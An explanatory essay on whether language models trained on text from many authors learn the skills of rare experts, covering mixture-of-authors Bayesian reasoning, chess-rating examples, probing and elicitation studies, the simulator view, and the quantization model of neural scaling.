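# Whether a language model learns the full range of human thinking or only that of its common authors

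## How a language model learns to imitate many authors at once

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train them on text by millions of people, from physicists and novelists to schoolchildren and forum users, and few of those people are expert at any given thing. Researchers also train such models on collections of chess games, which likewise come from a few champions and a great many casual players. Does a model trained this way learn what the rare experts can do, or mostly the habits of everybody else? Part of the answer is that models aren't trained to write like an average person.

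### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a model of chess games, a token might be a single character of the recorded moves. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens before it, or p(next token | text so far).

During training, the model processes real documents and assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. The penalty at each position is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits, and one in a thousand gives about 10. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine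 its behaviour) to reduce this loss slightly. The result is a base model. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or a chess move is good, so if a player in the training text blundered, the model gets a lower loss by giving the blunder a higher probability.

Most people never use a base model. Companies fine-tune it before releasing it, either by training it further on chosen examples, such as sample conversations, or by rewarding it for good answers. This makes a chatbot answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

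A language model turns incoming text into probabilities through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations and that later computation can use. The model usually represents a feature as a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of the numbers. Andreas recounts an early example from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a small model on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found one number in its activations that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they forced that number up or down, the model wrote happier or angrier reviews.

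Researchers usually look for features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. Probe results are easy to overinterpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well the same property can be predicted from the input text alone. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on whether models represent their users' demographics, and found that some of the claims held up but that the text alone largely explained others. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats Belinkov's earlier warning that even a property a probe reads perfectly may play no part in what the model writes.

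### The training data as a mixture

Call whoever produced a piece of training data its author, whether that person wrote a text or played a recorded game. Each author a has a distribution p(x | a), the probability that this author would produce the text x. Each also has a weight w(a), the author's share of the data. The training distribution is then a mixture:

p(x) = Σₐ w(a) · p(x | a)

The sum runs over all authors. We can divide them as finely or broadly as we like, from individual people to classes such as "strong players".

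The best possible prediction of the next token follows from the rules of probability. First, Bayes' rule gives the probability that author a wrote the text so far:

p(a | text so far) = w(a) · p(text so far | a) / p(text so far)

The prediction then averages what each author would do next, using those probabilities as weights:

p(next | text so far) = Σₐ p(a | text so far) · p(next | text so far, a)

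An author's share of the training data affects a language model's predictions most at the beginning of a text. As the text goes on, the predictions come to depend mainly on the evidence in the text about who wrote it.

The training loss pushes a language model towards this calculation without anyone programming it in. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) expresses any predictor's expected loss as the loss of this posterior-weighted average plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the average's. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two agree exactly, so the weighted average is the only predictor that minimises the training loss.

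### A champion among 10,000 games

Chess provides a concrete example of this arithmetic because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score about 91%. Ratings are relative to the pool of players, so a 2000 rating on a website and a 2000 rating in tournament play do not represent the same strength.

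Suppose a top player has the white pieces in one out of every 10,000 games in the training data, and that for each move White makes, a top player is 1.3 times as likely to choose it as an ordinary player. Strong and weak players make many of the same moves, so a single move gives very little evidence of which kind of player White is. But the ratios multiply, so the evidence grows with each move.

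| White's moves so far | Likelihood ratio | Probability that White is a top player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.14% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 2,600 | 21% |
| 40 | 36,000 | 78% |
| 50 | 498,000 | 98% |

After 40 moves the likelihood ratio is 1.3⁴⁰, or about 36,000. Multiplying this by the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. The constant ratio is a simplification, since some moves are forced and a few are very revealing. The result also depends heavily on the ratio. At 1.2 per move, the probability after 40 moves would be 13%, and at 1.1 it would be under half a percent.

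Suppose that White has a difficult winning move, which a top player would find 60% of the time and an ordinary player 5% of the time. If the model saw only the position, the best prediction would give the winning move a probability of about 5%. If it also saw the previous 40 moves, the best prediction would be 48%. A header stating White's rating could have the same effect in one line. Researchers use the term "conditioning" for giving the model a context that picks out one kind of author.

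The sum can also favor weak moves. If White has been dropping pieces all game, the best prediction puts a good deal of probability on another blunder, and a model that always predicted the strongest move would have a higher loss. Often, though, the author hardly affects the prediction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that even a hypothesis with 95% of the weight may barely change the prediction if the other hypotheses predict much the same token. For example, when there is one obvious recapture, a champion and a club player both make it.

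The formula assumes that p(next | text so far, a) is available for every author, but a real model has to learn it from the data. Recognising a champion may be much easier than playing like one. A model could learn the ratio of 1.3 from superficial signs, such as the choice of opening, without learning to find the winning move.

### How close trained networks come

Feder and Urbanke measured how close real networks come to the ideal, using artificial sources for which they could compute the ideal exactly. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences whose hidden parameters changed from one sequence to the next. In the simplest case, the sequences were tosses of a biased coin. They trained one network only on coins that landed heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every bias. On test sequences from the 20% and 80% coins, the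 first network's loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits.

They also trained networks on an equal mixture of three families of sources, without labeling the families. This is a small version of the problem of imitating many authors. After four tokens, the four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal.

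Small networks fell short when the structure was harder to discover. In one test, each symbol represented a hidden pair of independent values, and the pairing changed from sequence to sequence. Two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer networks trained on four times as many sequences nearly closed the gap between that predictor and the ideal, with an excess loss of 0.040 bits compared with the ideal 0.038.

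In another test, which used sources outside the training family, the networks still predicted poorly after 1,024 tokens, as does the ideal predictor for the training family. A longer context can change how much weight the networks give each source covered in training, but it can't add a new source.

These networks are tiny, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also note that matching the ideal loss doesn't prove that a network computes the posterior internally. More importantly for this question, each of the three families supplied a third of the data, so the experiment didn't test whether a network can learn a source as rare as a chess champion.

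### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas illustrated a mixture of authors with a toy case, an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who lists things he or she believes.

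Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and used them to train an LSTM language model (an older neural network design than the transformer). The articles included no information about who had written them. Andreas then sampled new articles from the trained model. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author.

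Those shares are close to the one-third each in the training data. About two thirds of the samples kept to a single coherent set of beliefs, even though the model as a whole has no particular set of beliefs. If the model had blended its authors, nearly every sample would have mixed A's beliefs with B's.

The model's activations represented the type of author, and this representation influenced what the model wrote. A linear probe on the model's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the model produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

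The toy example may not support more than that, because its authors are equally common and differ in belief, not ability.

A single proposition can also reveal an author's type, because an A-type author never states anything found only on B's list. Skill is harder to infer, as the chess arithmetic suggests. Andreas grants that real models infer an author's traits much less cleanly than in this example.

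### Real models and real authors

Large models infer a surprising amount about who wrote a text. The essayist Gwern, in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, calls this ability "truesight". By Gwern's account, models can identify an author's age, nationality and sex, and often the name of a well-known author, from as little as a paragraph. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation similar to the mixture formula: the strongest predictor of the next token is who is writing. This is probably an overstatement, since grammar and topic must determine more tokens than authorship does, but knowing the author does help predict the next token.

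*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how well models can identify an author from a single text. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. One set of texts consisted of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

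Topic explains only part of this. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, five keywords for each of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author of 76% of the papers.

No single reviewer can account for more than a tiny fraction of the training text, so a model can learn to recognise someone even when w(a) is very small. Recognition seems to depend on how much the model has seen of that person. Fable 5.2 named the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the forum over the past year, 13% of those by users who had posted 1 to 50 times, and 2% of those by inactive users. Among the ICML reviewers, its accuracy was 76% for people whose names it rated as very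 familiar and 0% for those it rated as unknown.

The journalist Kelsey Piper describes the same limit in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft but failed to identify friends who publish little under their own names. For one of them, it named two other people from the same small chat group, both close friends of hers. The mixture formula would predict this, because when the true author is missing, the weight goes to the nearest authors who are present.

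A model that can recognize an author's writing can sometimes imitate it too. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. Among accounts it rated as familiar, it named the target from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 it had identified from real comments, and for 9 of the 219 it had failed to identify. This is a lenient test because the model judged its own imitations, and imitating an expert's writing style is far from having the expert's ability.

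### Represented, done by default, brought out

What a model represents in its activations, what it does by default, and what someone can get it to do are easy to confuse. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) measured all three in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The test messages came from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some of these people wanted recognition for it, and others wanted criticism.

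A probe distinguished the two with 100% accuracy on phrasings it had not seen, where a classifier using only the words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model held back unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. When Kwon steered the model by adding a vector to its activations as it wrote, the figure rose to 98%. The probe worked almost as well on the base model, so the feature came from the original training on text. Three of the six models in the main comparison already respected the sender's wish most of the time, so the gap between representing that wish and acting on it is not universal.

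*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a wider gap between probes and models' answers in a task about authorship. Six base models and their fine-tuned versions had to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock scored them with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a judge ranks the texts backwards. For short chat messages, probes on the activations reached a median of 1.35. The models' own answers mostly scored near or below zero, and the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81. Garg's warning applies here, because a classifier using plain word frequencies reached 1.73. The probes show that the activations contained usable information about authorship, but that information may have been no deeper than word frequencies.

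Fine-tuning made the answers worse by 0.34 on average. Placing 16 labelled examples in the prompt improved them in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages. Judged only by their default answers, these models would have seemed unable to tell human from machine.

A latent capability is a skill that a model's weights support but its default behaviour doesn't show. Elicitation is getting the model to show that skill, for example through prompts, steering, fine-tuning or different ways of sampling the output. Sometimes more computation is enough. When Desai and colleagues raised Fable 5.2's reasoning setting from the lowest to the highest, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts that it rated as only a little familiar.

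Failing to elicit knowledge from a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a better prompt may exist. Gwern quotes the line "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Successful fine-tuning can also mislead, because the new examples may teach the model something it didn't know. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data of one base model. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on the chat messages were backwards.

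## The two main views and the questions that divide them

A language model may have skills in its weights that it doesn't show, so people can agree about what a model does and disagree about what it learned. Some think a model is limited to what common authors can do, because the skills of a few exceptional people leave little trace in its weights. Others think it also learns the features behind rare skill, even if it seldom uses them. Much of this debate has taken place on forums and blogs, and several of the best points are in the comments.

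### Why common authors might set the limit

Secretorum's essay *The Soul of the Writer*, also posted on LessWrong, disputes the popular idea that language models mirror the human soul. Its first reason is that people who write a lot are an odd sample of humanity. Some of the noblest minds have been writers, but they are outliers, and a great many people have never written anything that ended up in a training set. Among those who have, Secretorum expects a surplus of "loudmouths", "know-it-alls" and attention-seekers. The people who post online the most may not be the wisest or the most level-headed.

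In terms of the mixture formula, these people have too large a weight w(a). The essay gives no figures for this, and its complaint is more about temperament than ability. Selection can also favour experts. Physicists write far more about physics than other people do, so they may well be the common authors on that subject.

The essay's other reason is that written reasoning is only a small part of the mind. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that deliberate reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. Recognising a face, catching a ball and judging someone's motives feel easy because these abilities evolved over millions of years, while mathematics and logic feel hard because they are recent. On this account, a language model captures only the part of the mind that evolution has refined least. Changing the weight given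 to each author would not help, because none of them wrote the older knowledge down.

A chess champion escapes both complaints, because the moves are all on record. The argument that common players would still drown out the champion is about averages. Suppose a model reproduces its training mixture perfectly, and someone samples complete texts or games from it without giving it any context. The average score of those samples, on any measure of quality, is then the average score of the training data:

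E[score] = Σₐ w(a) · E[score | a]

In the earlier example of one champion among 10,000 games, a perfect imitator that sees only the position plays the difficult winning move 5.0055% of the time. Without the champion in the data, the figure would be 5%.

That result is sound about default behaviour, but it doesn't show that the weights lack the champion's way of playing. A revealing context or a different sampling method would change the number.

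People often confuse this argument with the claim that a model can't surpass the *best* of its authors. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a LessWrong post about future versions of OpenAI's GPT models, states that claim fairly before rejecting it. The reasoning is that humans wrote the text, so a model that could imitate every human writer would have nothing left to learn. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the text and the model doesn't need to know it. But a model that couldn't surpass its best author could still match a champion. One commenter adds that human experts specialise, so a model that equalled the best human in every field would be far more capable than any one person.

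The incentive argument is more damaging than the averaging argument, because it implies that the champion's features never form at all. Rare skill barely affects the loss, so training has little reason to produce it. Ward A, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A human reader cares whether the model knows the country. The training loss counts that token no more heavily than "capital" after "the". (Ward A finds this a reason to be impressed, since models became good at what people care about as a side effect.)

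In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the training objective to a closed-book exam in which a model must recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. In his view, the internet contains demonstrations of thinking, but they are "entangled" with knowledge, and a model has to absorb a great deal of that knowledge to learn the thinking.

The theory behind this worry comes from the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, although he wasn't writing about champions. In his view, brains and language models both face a problem of "cognitive economy" because they have limited computation and must use it where it reduces prediction error most. Such a system won't improve a prediction if doing so takes too much computation. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on casual games might never devote the capacity needed to predict a champion's deepest moves. Its capacity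 would then matter as much as its training data.

### Why a model might learn rare features anyway

A short reply to *The Soul of the Writer* on LessWrong first claims that the distribution of authors doesn't *necessarily* have an important effect on the features a model learns. The reply opens with the line "The prior is not the gears." The prior is the set of weights w(a), the probability of each kind of author before the model has read anything, and the gears are the features, the machinery that computes a prediction.

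This reply is worth taking seriously because a feature such as "this king is short of defenders" helps to predict the moves of almost anyone who plays chess, so training on ordinary games should push a model to learn it. The champion's small share of the data then matters only for what the champion alone sees, and the reply doesn't include an estimate of how much that is.

The next claim is that some features classify common kinds of authors, but the model also represents, "to some degree", all other common features of human cognition found in any kind of author. "To some degree" means that a representation can be poor. "Common features of human cognition" are things like planning or doubt, which occur in many people, including unusual ones. A skill that only a handful of people have ever had isn't obviously among them.

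According to the reply, training on text refines the features, and fine-tuning then assembles them into an agent, something that pursues goals. A feature that exists in the base model can be useful later even if it doesn't influence the model's ordinary output.

The last example is chess. If a sufficiently powerful model learns to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, the features for doing so are in the model and can be found, even though most players are worse than he is.

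The argument depends on what counts as predicting Carlsen's moves. A model could predict many of them without being any good at chess, either because a club player would have made the same moves or because it had memorised his published games. Prediction shows skill only if it covers his difficult moves in positions the model has never seen. A model that can predict those must have some way of finding strong moves, though perhaps not Carlsen's way. On this reading the conclusion is close to a truism, and the dispute is over whether training ever produces such a model. The reply assumes that a "sufficiently powerful" model would get that far, but gives no argument for it.

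Gwern had already argued that it does in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3. In Gwern's account, as the loss falls, a model first learns which letters are frequent, then which words exist, then grammar and which words go together. These lessons are easy and reduce the loss a lot. After that, the model can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest," and estimates that each of these harder lessons reduces the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

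This answers the incentive argument only if training continues long enough, on a large enough model, for the small gains to become worth having. Gwern concedes that rare problems may have too few examples for a model to do better than memorise the answers. Generalisation comes from moderately rare problems that are similar but not identical. Gwern also lists ways the idea might have failed: the subtle signals might have needed more text than exists, or the model might have gone on absorbing surface facts forever. After GPT-3, Gwern concluded that these fears were mistaken in general, but GPT-3 was weaker evidence about skills as rare as a champion's.

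The blogger nostalgebraist watched the same models but remained sceptical in a draft titled *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The pseudonymous writer janus replied, agreeing that a crux was whether a falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

### Predictors and simulators

In 2022 janus proposed that models like GPT-3 are best thought of as simulators. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains the idea with a story about a user who asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. GPT was at first continuing a text in which someone asks a question, and such texts often contain bad answers. The new wording had it continue a text about a very intelligent speaker instead.

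Janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters it writes to things that obey those laws. A student's failed exam is evidence about the student rather than the laws of physics. In the same way, a bad answer shows the limits of one character, and another prompt may produce a better one. A strong model can simulate weak characters as easily as a good novelist can write fools. On this view, the averaging argument is much weaker, because the average over all characters doesn't limit any one of them.

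The simulator idea doesn't guarantee that a model can simulate a highly capable character, because the model may imitate a champion's style without being able to find the winning move. "Simulator" also describes the model's output, not how the model produces it. An actor can play a general by studying the period and the script, without thinking as the general thought. A model's ability to imitate an expert therefore doesn't show whether it has the expert's features or a simpler substitute.

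In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) goes further than janus and argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list a large number followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author picked two primes and multiplied them. But the product comes first on the page, so a model has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder than multiplying. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to report what happened, but to predict the results, a model would have to work out how the experiment would turn out.

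*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* adds the example of records of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. People may have typed up the games, but a model that played at Stockfish's level would predict them better than one that played at a human level. In 2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gave the hypothetical example of doctors writing case notes on a disease that none of them understands. They only record what happens, such as a bat farmer coming in with a cough and later developing a fever. A model could guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but it would need something like a theory of the disease to predict case after case accurately.

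These examples refute the claim that training on human text must limit a model to human ability. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported that even skilled Google engineers had made this claim, and had dropped it after hearing a similar example about cracking codes. But the examples don't show that a model will actually exceed human ability.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this in a reply to Yudkowsky with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A trained player that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, and we learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, a model that predicts champions badly may never learn to predict them better, even though doing so would lower its loss.

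Christiano had also asked, in his first reply, where a model's most useful thinking comes from. The model might work out an answer for itself and use it to predict what a person will write, or it might reach the answer by predicting, one step at a time, how a person would reason. He suggested testing this by asking a model to predict how a news story will end, and then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans wrote down. Christiano expected models to have a large effect on the world well before they were good enough for this question to stop mattering.

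His distinction matters for rare authors too. If a model works things out for itself in order to predict, it could acquire an expert's skill from many kinds of data, and the expert's own writing might be a small part of what it needs. A model that mostly copies steps of reasoning depends heavily on whose steps are on record and how often, so it would learn little from an expert who publishes conclusions without the reasoning.

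In this thread, the commenter titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game, with all computer games removed. Titotal argued that it would learn to model Carlsen at his best, which "would require a brilliant understanding of chess", but that Stockfish would still crush it because it would be learning *human* chess. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events, so a good enough predictor trained on game records that begin with the winner's name could play at a superhuman level when given a record that starts by naming White as the winner. Titotal wasn't convinced and called this pattern matching on human games. Neither doubted that such a model could learn to play like Carlsen, but they disagreed about whether it could play better than him.

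We may be able to infer less from the form of the training task than either side supposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that humans are also predictors, of what they will sense next, and that this hardly describes how they think. Kulveit makes a similar comparison. A friend of his helped analyse the collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, a job that requires a brain to predict the output of an enormous physics experiment. Brains that evolved under pressure to predict their surroundings turned out to be able to do this. What a predictor learns depends on its data, structure and limits, and we can't infer it from the task.

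### A position in between

Features behind rare skill may form but be weak, incomplete, or hard to reach. The reply's phrase "to some degree" is close to this view, as is Gwern's concession about rare problems.

gentic.news describes a 2026 paper, *Why Larger Models Learn More*, that gives the idea a mechanism. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Anthropic trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Common tasks claimed neurons first and then overwrote the signals from rare ones. Small models picked up a rare task briefly and forgot it again, while larger models suffered less from this interference. On this account a small model may have room for a rare skill and still lose it, because the updates from common text keep undoing what the rare text taught. Then there would be no single answer to whether models learn rare skills. It would depend on the size of the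 model and the rarity of the skill.

The best way to improve a model depends on why it falls short. Suppose a chess model has a weak feature for a certain kind of sacrifice, one that responds to obvious cases but misses subtle ones. The model needs more examples, and a clever prompt won't help much. If it has a champion's sense of position but can't calculate far enough ahead to use it, it needs better calculation, and more examples of good positional play wouldn't help. If the whole skill is present but few contexts activate it, a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning should bring it out almost immediately.

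A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that even if a model could in principle exceed its authors, it has to separate signal from noise and needs another source of information about which behaviours in its data are worth imitating. If that information comes from human ratings, the commenter adds, the raters' own intelligence will limit how far the model can improve.

The middle position is probably the easiest to believe, but it can explain almost any result. Its supporters can take a strong performance as evidence that the model had learned the feature, and still attribute a weak one to the feature being hard to reach. The position is only useful if it predicts how well a model of a given size will perform after a given number of examples.

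### What would settle it

Five questions do most of the work in this dispute.

1. Does learning a rare skill lower the loss enough for training to produce it? Kulveit's economy of limited computation suggests that it often won't, and Gwern's last bits suggest that it eventually will. The answer must depend on how much the skill helps each time it comes up, how often it comes up, and what else the model could learn with the same capacity.

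2. Do strong and weak behaviour share internal features? If they do, the first question loses much of its importance, because ordinary games would pay for most of what a champion needs. Yudkowsky and Kulveit disagree about a case that bears on this. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts someone's errors to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. On that picture, a model that expects a blunder may also know the better move. Kulveit thinks that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it, and that random errors are mostly not worth predicting. A model of a weak player would then look inside much like a weak player, and a model of a strong player might need separate machinery.

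3. Does the crowd cap the output? The averaging formula says that unprompted samples from a perfect imitator are as good as the data on average. But if different people make different mistakes, the most popular answer can be better than nearly everyone's individual answers, and a model that always gave the most popular answer could outplay the people it learned from. If they all make the same mistake, it will make it too.

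4. Does fine-tuning reveal skills or build them? The reply to *The Soul of the Writer* needs it to do a good deal of revealing, since the features are supposed to be there already. A commenter on *Nostalgebraist's new essay on… many things?* thinks that this stops being true with enough reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In large amounts, the commenter says, it "actually creates new circuitry". A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had already called the debate about models trained purely on human text "academic in 2024", given how much other training developers were adding. That is right about how capable finished models can become. It also makes the origin of any given skill harder to establish, because a champion-level chatbot might owe its level to the champions in its data or to the training that came afterwards.

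5. What never reaches text? The essay's answer is nearly everything that the body knows. There is a less exotic gap as well. Yudkowsky notes that people spend hours or days on text that a model must predict token by token, with a fixed number of layers for each one. The drafts, the dead ends and the reasons for rejecting them are mostly missing from the page. A chess record has the same gap: it gives the move that the champion played and leaves out the ones that the champion considered and rejected.

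## Whether training gives a model reason to learn rare skills

How much a skill lowers a model's average loss depends on how often it helps and by how much. If a skill is relevant to a share f of tokens and saves d nats on each of them, the average loss falls by f × d. (A nat is the unit of loss that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.)

A skill that lowers the loss by half a nat on one token in a million would reduce an average loss of 2 nats per token to 1.9999995, a change nobody would notice on the loss curve. But over ten trillion tokens of training text, the same skill would apply ten million times and lower the total loss by five million nats.

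Five million nats is about 900 kilobytes, or 450,000 weights at 16 bits each. If we think of a model as a way of compressing its training text, a skill that takes up less space than this is worth learning, because it shortens the compressed text by more than it lengthens the model. Training doesn't involve this calculation, though, and whether the model achieves the saving depends on its capacity and on how clearly the skill stands out from everything else in the batch.

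The same arithmetic applies to the earlier chess example, in which a top player finds a difficult winning move 60% of the time and an ordinary player 5% of the time. When a header identifies White as a top player, a model that gives the move a probability of 60% instead of 5% lowers its loss on that move by about 1.1 nats on average. Suppose that White faces four such positions in a game of 80 moves, counting both sides, and that a top player has White in one game in 10,000. The reduction is then about 0.000006 nats per move, more than ten times that for the one-in-a-million skill. In a general collection of text where chess moves were one token in a thousand, the reduction per token would be a thousand times smaller. Training only on chess therefore gives a model far more reason to learn a champion's skill than training on everything does.

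### Limited capacity and noisy batches

A weight that serves one skill is less free to serve another, so a rare skill competes with everything else the same weights could do. Whether the model learns it depends on how much it reduces total prediction error in training per weight it uses. If one skill is ten times as rare as another, it has to reduce error ten times as much per use, or need a tenth of the weights, to compete equally. A larger model has room for more skills, including those that reduce error less per weight.

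Noise is the other obstacle. In a batch of four million tokens, a one-in-a-million skill is relevant to about four, and the rest change the weights for unrelated reasons. Those unrelated changes partly cancel out from batch to batch, while the relevant tokens keep pushing the weights in roughly the same direction. After 100 times as many batches, the skill's accumulated push is 100 times as large but the random part is only about 10 times as large, so a long enough run can pick up a very faint signal.

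This assumes that the other tokens' effects are random, but *Why Larger Models Learn More*, the 2026 study in which common tasks overwrote rare ones in small models, suggests that they often aren't. A skill relevant to one token in ten million would also be missing from about two thirds of such batches, which leaves plenty of time for common tasks to overwrite it.

A rare skill is much easier to learn when most of its parts are common. In chess, for example, a feature that detects a king short of defenders improves the model's predictions in every game where a king is in danger, and ordinary players played nearly all of those games. To predict a champion's sacrifice, the model then has to learn only how the champion combines this feature with others, which should take fewer weights and fewer examples than learning everything from the champion's own games. An isolated fact, such as a stranger's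 date of birth, has no common parts to make it easier to learn.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of why a model's average loss falls smoothly with size and data while particular abilities can appear suddenly. In their theory, knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. A well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first. In the simplest version of the theory, these are the ones it uses most often.

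The theory assumes that frequencies of use follow a power law. The kth most common skill helps on a share of tokens

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. The assumption isn't outlandish. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same pattern for board positions in Connect Four and Pentago games by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself.

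Suppose now that each token depends on one skill and costs the same extra amount until the model learns that skill. Once the model has the n most common skills, the avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_n is the loss with n skills and L_∞ is the loss that would remain if the model had them all. The smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps.

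Model size, data and training time can each limit n, the number of skills a model learns. If every skill takes C weights, a model with N weights has room for about N/C skills. If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, a training set of D tokens supports only the skills for which D × p_k is at least τ, where p_k is the skill's frequency in the data. If learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, a skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as many training steps. A one-in-a-million skill has ten million examples in ten trillion tokens, so a shortage of data probably wouldn't stop a model from learning it.

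Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones, and a flag indicated which task to do. The tasks' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task quite suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency. Networks that were too small or had too little data didn't learn the rarer tasks. This is what the incentive argument predicts, but the tasks had almost nothing in common, so learning the others couldn't help a network learn a rare one.

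Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They measured how the loss fell with size in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, and got α = 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, they grouped 10,000 tokens by whether their predictions seemed to rely on the same weights, and treated each group as a skill. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The smallest Pythia model already predicted all 10,000 tokens correctly and confidently, so this test couldn't detect skills that only larger models have.

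How much rare skills matter depends heavily on the exponent. At 1.083, a skill needed for one token in a million is about the 33,000th most common, and one needed for one in a billion is about the 20 millionth. Roughly 40% of tokens depend on skills rarer than one in a million. At 1.24, that share is about 8%. In both cases, rare skills are negligible individually but not collectively. This fits Gwern's argument about the last bits, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a champion's skill.

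### Later tests of the theory

A power-law loss curve is weak support for the theory because other mechanisms can produce one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that Barkeshli and colleagues observed power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative to the quantization model, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. A language model would then learn rare skills sooner than their frequency alone would suggest. The Domino model's predictions seem to fit published scaling results better than the quantization model's. But if skill frequencies fall with an exponent of exactly 1, both models predict that making a language model larger brings no improvement. This is plainly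 wrong, and the exponent of 1.083 is uncomfortably close to 1.

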